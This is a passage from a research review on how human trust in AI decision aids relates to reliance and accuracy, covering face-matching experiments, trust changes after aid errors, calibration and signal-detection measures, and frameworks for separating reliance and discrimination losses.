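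The other results do not support the obvious interpretation, that people who liked AI followed it more and so suffered more from its errors. That would be the mechanism of the 2024 experiment, with a bad aid in place of a good one. Pearson and colleagues also calculated the criterion, c, which measures how far a person leans towards one response. Its average was negative, which on their definitions means a tendency to agree with the guidance, although they interpret it as a tendency to answer "real". This is because they counted an answer as a hit or a false alarm according to whether the *guidance* was right. Consistent with this, calculating c from the numbers of predictions that people agreed with gives about −0.29 for AI guidance and −0.24 for human guidance, close to the reported −0.32 and −0.27.

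Attitudes to AI had no significant relation with c, although c should have become more negative if favourable attitudes had led people to follow the guidance more. By the same arithmetic, a higher switch rate shifts c about twice as far as d′. The link between attitudes and d′ also remained (−0.13) when the researchers accounted for how much people said they had used the guidance.

So people with a favourable view of AI apparently judged the faces less well without following the guidance noticeably more. Perhaps they looked less carefully when an AI had already given an answer, as the correlations between trust and monitoring would suggest. Or they may already have been worse at spotting generated faces, which a baseline phase would have revealed. The questionnaire also asked about AI in society rather than trust in this particular aid, and people answered it after seeing 80 of the aid's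 predictions. Seeing those predictions may have affected their answers, since Colombatto and colleagues showed through random assignment that receiving an AI's advice can raise confidence in it.

### More trust in computers, equal influence

Participants in Pearson and colleagues' study followed AI and human guidance about equally. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had found the same in a face-matching task, and had also measured trust. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper survey containing 12 pairs of faces. For two of the three groups, the survey labeled each pair "same person" or "different people", and attributed the labels to a computer in one group and to a human in the other. The third group saw no labels. Each pair had one label in half of the labeled surveys and the opposite label in the rest, so half the labels were wrong.

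Volunteers first said whether they trusted a computer, a human or themselves to identify a person, depending on their group. They trusted the computer more than the human, but the two sources' labels had the same influence. A label moved people's ratings by one step on a seven-step scale from certainly different to certainly the same, but did not affect how well they told matching pairs of faces from non-matching ones. Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how much similarity people required before calling a pair a match, and that people still paid attention to the faces.

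This is evidence against a simple version of the first link, in which a more trusted source always has more influence. It is weaker evidence on whether a person's trust in the computer predicts their reliance on it, because it compares groups who answered about different sources. Labels may also influence people who do not consciously decide to rely on them, in which case a question about trust would not capture the whole process.

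### What the aid's accuracy can explain

The studies that bear most directly on reliance or benefit differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Aid's accuracy | Trust question | When asked | What more trust went with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and colleagues | 95% | This aid | Before use | Larger gain |
| Pearson and colleagues | 50% | AI in general | After use | Poorer discrimination |
| Warren and colleagues | 50% | This aid | After use | More reliance, if the overall figure is right |
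| Ranes and colleagues | 70% or 90% | Automation in general, then this aid | Before and after use | No detectable difference in reliance |
| Colombatto and colleagues, second study | No single figure | AI's information for this event | Before use | No detectable difference in benefit |
| Howard and colleagues | 50% | Computers in general | Before use | No more influence than a less trusted human source |

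The aid's accuracy can explain why studies disagree about the second link. Relying on automation raised the aviators' scores, while relying on coin-toss guidance went with lower accuracy in Pearson and colleagues' study, and the gain formula predicts both results. If trust increases reliance, it should therefore help people who use a good aid and harm people who use a coin-toss one. The 2024 experiment fits the first prediction. Pearson and colleagues' result is in the direction of the second, but they found no relation between attitudes and following the guidance, so it is doubtful that reliance was the cause.

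Accuracy cannot explain the disagreements about the first link, because how often an aid is right does not determine whether trusting people follow it more than others do. It also cannot explain the null result from Mueller and colleagues, whose aid made no errors, so greater reliance could only have helped. General questions about trust, questions asked late and small samples recur among the weak results, including that one, while the 2024 experiment had none of these weaknesses. Measurement is therefore a likely reason for the difference, but the studies also used different tasks, and none varied only the wording or timing of the trust question.

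A single experiment could test the role of accuracy by asking everyone the 2024 trust question, then randomly assigning them to an aid that was right 95%, 80% or 50% of the time. If people were right 80% of the time alone, and trusting users switched in 70% of disagreements and the others in 30%, the interaction would be +6 points with the best aid, zero with the middle one and −12 with the worst. The real loss with the worst aid would probably be smaller, since Carragher and Hancock's near-chance aid reduced its users' accuracy only slightly.

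## How trust changes as people use an aid

The near-chance aid may have done so little harm because its users stopped believing it partway through. If so, a trust rating taken at the start would no longer have been accurate by the end. Any test of trust as a moderator has this problem, because the analysis treats trust as a fixed property of each person even though the aided phase can change it.

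Suppose people's trust while using an aid correlates at 0.3 with their gain, and the trust rating they gave beforehand correlates at 0.6 with their trust during use. If the earlier rating is related to gain only through trust during use, its correlation with gain will be 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The more people's trust changes relative to one another's after that rating, the weaker the interaction will look.

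Measuring trust after people have used an aid is worse than measuring it beforehand, because the benefit they got may have produced the trust. Ratings taken during the aided phase show what happened just before trust changed, but rating the aid after every answer may make people watch it more closely than usual. Carragher and colleagues measured trust before and after the aided phase. Their pre-registered tests used only the earlier ratings, and they used the later ones to look for change.

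### Before and after the face-matching task

Average trust rose from 7.46 to 7.78 out of 10 during the aided phase, and self-confidence rose from 5.90 to 6.26. Both changes are small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The paper doesn't test them for significance. With 160 people and the published spread of the ratings, each change would be significant if people's earlier and later ratings correlated above about 0.35, which is likely for a question repeated within minutes.

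Participants rated both the system and themselves slightly higher afterwards, by about the same amount, so average relative trust hardly changed, going from 1.56 to 1.52. They had estimated their baseline accuracy at 64%, but thought they would have got 69% of the aided pairs right without help. Carragher and colleagues point out that this increase could be a return to an earlier opinion, since participants had predicted 72% before they started.

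The yes-or-no answers changed as follows among all 160 participants.

| Question | Changed in the system's favour | Changed against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do you trust it to help? (afterwards: did it help?) | 14 of 30 | 6 of 130 |
| Which is more accurate, you or the system? | 9 of 26 | 19 of 134 |
| Would you prefer a human or the system as a partner? | 11 of 34 | 3 of 126 |

In the first row, 47% of the people who had not trusted the system later said they trusted that it had helped, while only 5% of those who had trusted it said it had not. The two groups were very different sizes, so these percentages alone are weak evidence that distrust is much more fragile than trust. Twenty people changed their answer, 14 from distrust to trust and 6 from trust to distrust. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The question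 was also worded differently the second time, and someone can admit that a system helped with a few pairs without trusting it any more.

The second row shows the opposite pattern. People who decided that they were better than the system outnumbered those who decided that the system was better, which fits the rise in self-confidence.

### What people can learn without feedback

Participants in that experiment got no feedback on the 40 aided pairs, so they had to judge the aid in other ways, most obviously by whether it agreed with them.

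People who judge an accurate aid by how often it agrees with them will tend to underestimate it. If errors are independent, a person who is right on 82% of face pairs will agree with a 95% accurate aid on about 79% of them. Someone who treated their own answers as correct would therefore conclude that the aid was 79% accurate, and a person who is right on 70% of pairs would put it at 68%. Judging by agreement should have lowered people's trust in an aid they knew to be 95% accurate, but their trust rose. People may have looked at the faces again after seeing the aid's answer and noticed a resemblance they had missed. They could also have taken the 95% on faith and counted disagreements as their own mistakes, but then their self-confidence should have fallen.

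Agreement is more useful for detecting a very bad aid. A person who is right on 75% of pairs would agree with Carragher and Hancock's best aid on about 74% of pairs and with their near-chance aid on about 52%. Users of the near-chance aid may have realised that something was wrong from this low agreement.

People who know little about the task cannot make even this check. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions about science, logic and probability that people in a preliminary test answered correctly only 47% of the time. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, which argued for one of two answers. The assistant had argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the earlier conversations, depending on the group.

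When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the good assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, and the researchers conclude that the assistant's record made no difference. Participants' reliance tended to be high from the beginning and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. They did not build up trust in a good assistant.

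### Initial faith and visible errors

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) described a similar pattern two decades earlier in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. In three studies using the soldier-spotting task, students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

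People may underuse an aid partly because they notice its errors without keeping count of their own. According to the summary of this work in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015), disuse disappeared when participants received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with theirs.

### Trust after every answer

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how people's trust in an aid changed after each answer. The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. They rated their confidence, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether that answer was correct.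 Because there were only two options, they could also tell whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how accurate it was. The table gives the average change in trust after each combination of answers, also expressed in standard deviations (d).

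| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Change in trust | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 | 1.48 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 | 0.92 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 | 1.17 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 | 0.85 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 | 1.00 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 | 1.10 |

The two missing combinations occur only when a person abandons an answer that the aid agrees with. Hardly anyone did this, and the gain formula assumes that nobody does.

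The aid's failures moved trust about three times as far as its successes. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing trials that differed only in whether the aid was right. Failures changed trust by 0.66 standard deviations more than successes did when the person's own answers were both wrong, and by 0.62 more when they were both right.

The change in trust also depended on whether the person could do the item alone. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong (d = 0.53). A wrong recommendation that the person ended up agreeing with lowered trust more when their first answer had been right, but this difference was small and not quite significant (d = 0.24, p = .07). The outcome also mattered after wrong advice, which lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led someone to give up a right answer and by 3.7 when they kept their answer (d = 0.36, p =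 .01). After correct advice, the outcome made no detectable difference.

Yang and colleagues attribute these patterns to biases in people's judgement. The larger effect of failures is not necessarily one. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for how a belief about an AI's accuracy should change with experience:

new belief = (S × old belief + successes) / (S + successes + failures),

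where S is the number of past observations that the old belief is worth. Someone who expects an aid to be right 80% of the time, with S = 10, should move to 9/11, or 81.8%, after one success and to 8/11, or 72.7%, after one failure. The failure moves the belief four times as far, simply because it is more surprising.

The effect of the person's own ability is also partly reasonable. An aid can improve someone's accuracy only on items they would get wrong, so a success on those items is better evidence that it is useful to them. The effect of the outcome is harder to justify, since the aid was equally wrong whether or not the person followed it. But people may follow wrong advice more often when they trust the aid highly, and high trust can drop by more.

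Judging from the matched comparisons, gains and losses of trust would cancel out for an aid that was right between 72% and 76% of the time. Trust after the last trial averaged 56.6 with the 70% aid, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. The aid's reliability had no detectable effect on the size of each change, so trust in the 70% aid probably ended up lower because that aid failed more often. Unlike participants in Dzindolet and colleagues' studies, Yang's did not show a general distrust of reliable aids, perhaps because they had expected some errors from the start.

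Participants' general tendency to trust machines, measured by questionnaire before they began, was still related to their trust in the aid after forty rounds of feedback. Each extra 10 points on the questionnaire was associated with 4.5 points more trust at the end, compared with 13 points for each extra 10 percentage points of reliability. A measure taken in advance can therefore help predict trust late in the session, which is necessary for testing trust as a moderator.

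Averages like these can make change look smoother than it is. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. People left their estimate unchanged in 67.3% of trials. Across all trials, the average change was about half the size given by the formula, but when people did change their estimates, the changes were close to that size. People were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected. They may not have reported small changes of mind, and an estimate of accuracy is only one part of trust.

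### When the error comes

If trust drops after a failure and recovers over the next few successes, an error just before people rate their trust should lower the rating most. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested this with 364 people. Each played the part of a military operator or a social media moderator and saw an AI classify 14 images. In three groups, the AI flagged something harmless as dangerous once, on the first image, the last image or one in between. A fourth group saw no mistakes. The mistakes were mild or severe, as rated by a separate group of people. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5.

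The timing of a mistake significantly affected trust (F(3, 348) = 6.90, p < .001), as did its severity (F(1, 348) = 4.28, p = .039). Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when the aid made a severe mistake on the last image. When the mistake on the last image was mild, trust was 3.35, slightly above the average of 3.27 for all the low-severity groups. The effect of timing depended on severity (p = .005), but this interaction weakened to p = .08 when the researchers excluded the groups that saw no mistakes.

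Freel and colleagues also conclude that people are less forgiving in a military setting, but the evidence is weak. In the military version, trust was 0.85 points lower when the last mistake was severe than when people saw no mistakes. In the social media version, it was 0.55 points lower. Only the military difference was significant, but the two are not far apart, and the setting had no significant effect in the main analysis.

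A single trust rating at the end of a study can't show whether a drop in trust is lasting or temporary. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) tracked 208 people across 14 legal cases, recording an answer before and after the AI's advice on each, which let them see trust recover. Trust fell after both early and late errors and soon returned. They found late errors less harmful, the opposite of what Freel and colleagues' result suggests. Both results could be true if people who have seen a system do well forgive a late error quickly, but not by the next question.

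In Kahr and colleagues' experiment, people relied on the AI less after early errors. After late errors, they reported less trust in it, but their reliance did not drop significantly.

### Over weeks and years

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session. In *The Confidence Equation*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, Kyootai Lee, Wooje Cho and two colleagues report six studies that they ran over three sessions each. Over 30 rounds, participants estimated a company's credit rating, received an AI's estimate, and decided whether to adjust their own. They also saw how accurate they and the AI had been.

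With experience, people adjusted their answers more towards the AI's estimates and became more accurate, and those who adjusted more made smaller errors. People rarely adopted the AI's estimate outright, and their final answers stayed closer to their own first impressions than to the AI's estimates. The researchers call this guarded trust, although they describe reliance.

Participants' first estimates for each case, made before they saw the AI's advice, also moved closer to the AI's estimates, apparently because they had learned something about how it rated companies. This makes gain harder to measure. If earlier sessions with the aid improve someone's unaided answers, the difference between their first and final answers will shrink, even though the aid has helped with both. Comparing final answers with a baseline from before the first session would count both benefits, along with any improvement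 from practice.

Patricia Kahr's Eindhoven dissertation of December 2025, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, covers a longer period. It includes the error-timing experiment, two others with legal cases, a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Kahr concludes that trust and reliance are related but develop differently. Early experiences can anchor people's behaviour, so they keep relying too much or too little for a while after the system's performance changes. Familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, which helps trust recover but is not always appropriate.

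The professionals interviewed for *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) had come to trust the system even though they could list its flaws. Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust because they made it harder to understand and control. The professionals also overrode decisions they knew were correct, in order to protect their colleagues' well-being. A measure of underreliance would count these overrides as errors, although distrust did not cause them. People who had given up on the tool would probably not have been interviewed, so the study may overstate how often trust survives.

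### The feedback loop

Trust can affect how much people rely on an aid, which affects what they notice about it, which in turn changes their trust. Lee and See describe trust as dynamic in this way, and what Hoff and Bashir call learned trust also comes partly from relying on the system.

The earlier figures show how the loop could sustain itself. A person who is right on 82% of face pairs and an aid that is right on 95% disagree on 212 pairs in 1,000. A person who switches to the aid's answer in 70% of disagreements overrules it on 64 pairs, and one who switches in 30% overrules it on 148. If neither gets feedback and both believe their own final answers, the first will conclude that the aid is right about 94% of the time and the second about 85%. Although they used the same aid, each person's estimate gives them a reason to keep switching at the same rate.

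The best-supported link in the loop is the last one, in which what people notice about an aid changes how much they trust it. Yang and colleagues randomly assigned people to aids of different reliability, gave them feedback, and found that their trust changed accordingly. The evidence that trust affects reliance is much weaker. The average correlation between the two was low in Patton's review, and late errors in Kahr and colleagues' experiment lowered trust without a significant drop in reliance.

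Some evidence suggests that people who rely more on an aid notice fewer of its errors. In the few small samples that Patton reviewed, people who trusted the automation more looked less at what it was doing. In the face-matching experiment, users who trusted the aid more also let more of its errors through, but nobody has reported whether the people who caught those errors trusted it less afterwards.

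None of these studies followed the same people through the whole loop. A study could do so by measuring trust at the start, giving a random half of the participants feedback, and recording what everyone looks at, how often they switch and how their trust changes. If the loop works as described, differences in trust should shrink in the group with feedback and persist in the group without it. Passport officers are closer to the group without feedback, because they seldom find out when they have wrongly let someone through.

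## How the match between trust and reliability is measured

An officer who never learns about their mistakes may trust a system too much or too little for years. To find out which, a researcher has to compare the officer's trust with the system's reliability, but the two are usually measured in different units. In the 2024 face-matching experiment, participants' average trust in the aid was 7.46 out of 10, and the aid was right on 95% of pairs. These figures don't show whether participants trusted the aid too much, too little or about the right amount. Trust ratings can show that one person trusts an aid more than another does, but not whether either person's trust matches the aid's reliability. Comparing people's trust with each other is enough to test the trust-by-phase interaction.

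### Trust ratings and estimated accuracy

An estimate of the aid's accuracy can be compared directly with its actual accuracy because both are percentages. Carragher and colleagues reported an average estimate of 88%, which was 7 points too low. Participants underestimated their own accuracy by even more, so they thought the aid was 24 points more accurate than they were, when the actual difference was 13 points. Their ratings from 0 to 10 could not have revealed either error.

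Averaging participants' estimates of a system's accuracy can hide errors in opposite directions. If the system is right 95% of the time, and half the participants guess 90% and half guess 100%, the average is right but every participant is off by 5 points. Averaging the sizes of the individual errors is therefore safer. These estimates also don't measure trust itself, because someone may believe that a system is right 95% of the time and still feel uneasy about letting it decide.

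People may not separate their trust in an AI from their estimate of its accuracy. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each one, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings correlated with one another at .87 to .93 and averaged 70, 70 and 72. Trust may follow estimated accuracy this closely, or participants may have set all three sliders to the same place because they looked similar.

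Even when everything is on one scale, researchers must choose which measure of performance to compare the trust ratings with. Ventura and colleagues used six measures of the AI's performance, including its accuracy, its precision (the share of its melanoma warnings that were correct) and its recall (the share of melanomas it detected). The slider ratings came closest to the accuracy of the predictions people had seen, while a 30-question trust questionnaire came closest to recall. With six measures, some match is likely by chance, and the researchers suspect that happened here.

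### Resolution and specificity

Lee and See plot a person's trust in a system against the system's capability. Well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. The slope corresponds to resolution, which is how much the person's trust changes with capability. Someone who rates their trust in every aid at 80 out of 100 looks perfectly calibrated with an aid that is right 80% of the time, but has no resolution.

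Researchers can study resolution by giving people aids of different reliability and comparing their trust ratings. They don't have to decide what a rating of 80 means, because resolution concerns differences. In Yang and colleagues' picture-memory experiment, final trust was 25 points higher with a 90% accurate aid than with a 70% accurate one, so trust followed reliability.

Trust has functional specificity when it differs between a system's parts or modes. It has temporal specificity when it follows changes from moment to moment, including in circumstances that affect what the system can do. Suppose a facial recognition system is right on 99% of recent photographs and 77% of old ones, with equal numbers of each. An officer who estimates 88% for every photograph is right about the average but off by 11 percentage points for both kinds. Detecting this error requires separate estimates for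 old and recent photographs.

The skin-lesion study shows how easy it is to confuse good and poor resolution in an analysis. Each participant saw one of five sets of predictions that differed in quality. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings and about 31% of the variation in calibration, which is the distance between the ratings and the performance measures. Ventura and colleagues take the larger figure as a sign that people noticed differences in quality.

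However, the subtraction alone can produce that figure. If everyone rated every set 70, the set would explain none of the variation in ratings but much of the variation in distance, because the AI's performance differs between sets. If ratings tracked the AI's performance perfectly, the set would explain variation in ratings but none in distance. The reported figures look more like the first case, in which resolution is poor.

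The researchers also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. They could not fit a stable statistical model of calibration over time, so they based this conclusion on how the trust ratings changed. Participants did not see the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

### Measures based on single answers

Another approach is to ignore what people report and look at what they do with each piece of advice. The most common measures of this kind come from Schemmer and colleagues (2023), whose work Raees and Papangelis review. Both require the person to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards:

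- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

In a task with two possible answers, the first measure is the switch rate when the aid is right (r1 in the gain formula), and the second is 1 minus the switch rate when the aid is wrong (1 − r2). Someone who switches at random in 70% of disagreements therefore scores 70% on the first and 30% on the second. Random switching always gives a total of 100%, so a higher total indicates that the person can tell good advice from bad. The table applies both measures to the rough switch rates worked out earlier for three face-matching experiments.

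| Participants | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept | Sum above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and colleagues, trusted the aid | 65% | 68% | 33 points |
| Carragher and colleagues, did not trust it | 41% | 85% | 26 points |
| Hua and colleagues | 49% | 60% | 9 points |
| Kokje and colleagues, last experiment | 59% | 84% | 43 points |

Trusting and distrusting users differ much more in the first two columns than in the last. On these estimates, trusting users were more willing to switch, but about as good as distrusting users at judging when to do so. Each participant in that experiment saw only two wrong answers from the aid, so the figures for right answers kept are imprecise. Better aids make fewer errors, which leaves less evidence about how people handle them.

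Older measures count only the final answers. They define overreliance as the share of wrong advice that the person ends up agreeing with, and underreliance as the share of right advice that the person ends up rejecting. These measures can give a very different impression. In the earlier example, the person is right on 82% of pairs, has a 95% accurate aid and switches in 70% of disagreements. In 1,000 pairs, they reject right advice 51 times. That is 5% of the 950 pairs on which the aid is right, but 30% of the 171 pairs on which it could have corrected them. The 5% figure is low because the person already agreed with most of the right advice before seeing it.

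### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how far they lean towards one answer. Its two standard measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64.

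In face matching, H is usually the share of matching pairs that a person calls "same", and F is the share of mismatching pairs that they call "same". A person who is right on 82% of each kind has H = 0.82 and F = 0.18, which gives a d′ of 1.83 and a c of 0. Using this approach, Howard and colleagues found that labels changed how similar two faces had to look before people called them a match.

Other researchers apply the same formulas to people's agreement with the advice. H is then the share of correct advice the person agrees with, and F is the share of incorrect advice they agree with. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, for example, participants chose between two plans, and a negative c meant a bias towards agreeing with the automation. Pearson and colleagues' study of computer-generated faces also defined H and F this way.

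The two versions can move in opposite directions, as the figures for the same 82% accurate person and 95% accurate aid show.

| What the person does | Accuracy | d′ for faces | d′ for advice | c for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 82% | 1.83 | 1.83 | 0 |
| Switches in 70% of disagreements | 91.1% | 2.69 | 0.92 | −1.15 |

Switching makes this person much better at the task but halves their d′ for advice. When they ignored the advice, they seemed good at telling right advice from wrong because their own answers were usually right. A low d′ for advice is therefore not evidence that an aid has done harm.

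Someone who copies every answer has H = 1 and F = 1, and z is infinite at 1. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* uses a common correction that replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials of that kind. When the aid gives 38 right answers and 2 wrong ones, as in the trust experiment, H becomes 0.987 and F becomes 0.75. The copier then gets a d′ of about 1.5 without having distinguished right advice from wrong. The correction distorts d′ little when there are many trials of both kinds, but an accurate aid gives few wrong answers.

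### Why acceptance should not match reliability

It is tempting to think that a well-calibrated user of a 95% accurate aid should accept 95% of its answers. Suppose someone does this at random in a task with two possible answers, and gives the opposite answer the rest of the time. They are right when they accept right advice or reject wrong advice, so their accuracy is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%.

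Accepting every answer would give 95%. The person's belief about the aid is correct, but acting on it in proportion costs them 4.5 points.

The aid gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so to beat it, a person must reject its wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate they reject its right ones. Someone who rejects half of the wrong answers does worse than the aid if they also reject more than about 2.6% of the right ones.

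Signal detection theory leads to the same number. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe a model in which people change how much evidence they require after seeing the advice. The best threshold is

β = (1 − p) / p,

where p is the probability that the pair is a match, given the aid's answer. If a 95% accurate aid displays "same", and matches and mismatches are equally common, β is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The officer should then answer "same" unless what they see is more than 19 times as probable with two different people as with one. In earlier experiments that Bartlett and McCarley cite, people moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough.

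### Two sources of lost accuracy

A person can lose some of an aid's benefit by following it too often, too seldom or on the wrong occasions. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a way to separate these losses. They object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, because it can produce contradictory diagnoses. For example, a team that does worse than its AI seems to rely on the AI too little, but a count of individual answers may point to accepting wrong advice as the problem. The usual definition also treats all mistakes alike, whether the person's answer and the AI's were about equally likely to be right or one was much more likely to be right.

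Their method compares four scores:

- R0, the baseline, is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better.
- R, the benchmark, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.
- Rm is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person, but chooses the best occasions.
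- B is the real person's score with the AI.

The two losses are then

reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R0) and discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R0).

In the example of the person who switches in 70% of disagreements, 1,000 pairs include 212 disagreements, and the aid is right in 171 of them. The baseline is the aid's accuracy of 95%, and the benchmark is the 99.1% that someone would reach by resolving every disagreement correctly. The person switches to the aid's answer 148 times and reaches 91.1%. An ideal decision-maker limited to 148 switches would switch only when the aid was right and reach 96.8%. The wrong amount of reliance therefore lowers accuracy by 2.3 points, and poor discrimination lowers it by another 5.7. Divided by the 4.1 points between baseline and benchmark, these losses are 0.55 and 1.40. They add up to more than 1 because the person did worse than the aid alone.

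The measured match between trust and reliability depends on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. One who always knows whether the person or the aid is right would follow the aid in 81% of disagreements. If the photographs gave no clue about when the aid is wrong, the ideal decision-maker would follow it in every disagreement. Following it in 90% is therefore relying on it too much by the first standard and too little by the second. Guo and colleagues mainly use a benchmark close to the first, which sets an upper limit on what anyone could achieve. They also check their conclusions against a lower benchmark that groups similar cases together.

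One reanalysis covered three published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding human judgement. The experiment was therefore almost no use for testing whether people and AI can do better together. In another, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either did alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. People also followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, and the original researchers had blamed such overreliance for the failure of explanations to help. Yet the reliance loss, meaning the accuracy lost by following the AI too often, was very small. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from following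 the AI on the wrong questions.

In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. They did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no. The form of the answer can therefore change how well people appear to use an AI.

### Doing no better than a coin

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with that of seven simple strategies for combining two opinions. Participants judged whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from a 93% accurate aid. Their performance came closest to that of the two least efficient strategies, whether the aid gave only its answer or also showed how strong its evidence was.

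Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, applied the same approach to Carragher and Hancock's five experiments and again found performance closest to the most inefficient models. The published averages from those experiments give a rough idea of the size of the shortfall. The table uses the group that saw the answers and similarity scores of a 97.6% accurate aid. The predictions are this report's own calculations from the group's average accuracy. They assume that nobody favoured either answer and that the person's errors and the aid's were independent.

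| Strategy | Accuracy | d′ for faces |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76.2% | 1.43 |
| Person with the aid, as observed | 86.6% | 2.22 |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | 86.9% | 2.24 |
| Defer to the aid 97.6% of the time | 97.1% | 3.79 |
| Average the two sets of evidence equally | 97.1% | 3.80 |
| Always defer to the better of the two | 97.6% | 3.95 |
| Weight the evidence by each side's ability | 98.2% | 4.20 |

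Deferring to the aid 97.6% of the time resembles the acceptance-matching example but loses much less accuracy, because the rest of the time the person uses their own judgement instead of giving the opposite answer. Even ideal weighting would have added less than a point to the aid's accuracy (last row), so there was little to gain from human judgement.

Tossing a coin to choose between one's own answer and the aid's would, on average, close half the gap between the person's accuracy and the aid's. The groups with good aids in those five experiments closed between 36% and 50% of it, so none did better than a coin. Someone who accepts too few of the aid's corrections but avoids some of its errors can reach the same score, so these results don't show that people chose at random.

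Participants in the later trust experiment did better and closed about 71% of the gap. On the earlier estimates, users who trusted the aid closed about 75% and those who did not closed about 50%. The second group was therefore about as accurate as if they had tossed a coin to choose between their own answer and the aid's whenever the two differed.

### How consistently researchers measure reliance

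Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies, most of them from 2023 to 2025, that measured whether people's reliance on AI was appropriate. Ten used the older definitions based on final answers, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a third approach, which classifies the AI's influence as beneficial or harmful.

These approaches classify the same event differently. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the AI's is right, and the person switches. This is appropriate reliance under the first approach, correct AI reliance under the second, and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. If the person and the AI are both wrong from the start and the person changes nothing, the case counts as overreliance under the first approach, while the second excludes it. Differences in overreliance between studies may therefore partly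 reflect different definitions.

Thirteen of the studies reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance, which is the larger loss when the aid is accurate. For example, the person who switches in 70% of disagreements misses 51 corrections in 1,000 pairs and accepts 29 errors. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, which shows whether a team did well but not why.

Fewer studies measured trust itself. Five used a trust-in-automation questionnaire and four used ratings of perceived trust, so even in research on appropriate reliance, many studies have no common trust measure to compare with people's behavior.

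## What has been tried to bring trust into line with reliability

Most methods for correcting people's trust make them follow an aid either more or less often, whether its advice is good or bad. In the running example of an 82% accurate person with a 95% accurate aid, 1,000 pairs include 171 possible corrections and 41 misleading answers. Suppose a warning makes this person more cautious. For every percentage point that their acceptance of corrections falls, their acceptance of misleading answers must fall by over four points (171 / 41 = 4.2). Otherwise the warning makes them less accurate, even though it reduces overreliance.

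When an aid is less accurate than its user, caution helps even if it makes the user equally less likely to follow correct and incorrect advice. A method that works with a poor aid may therefore do harm with a good one.

### Stating the aid's accuracy

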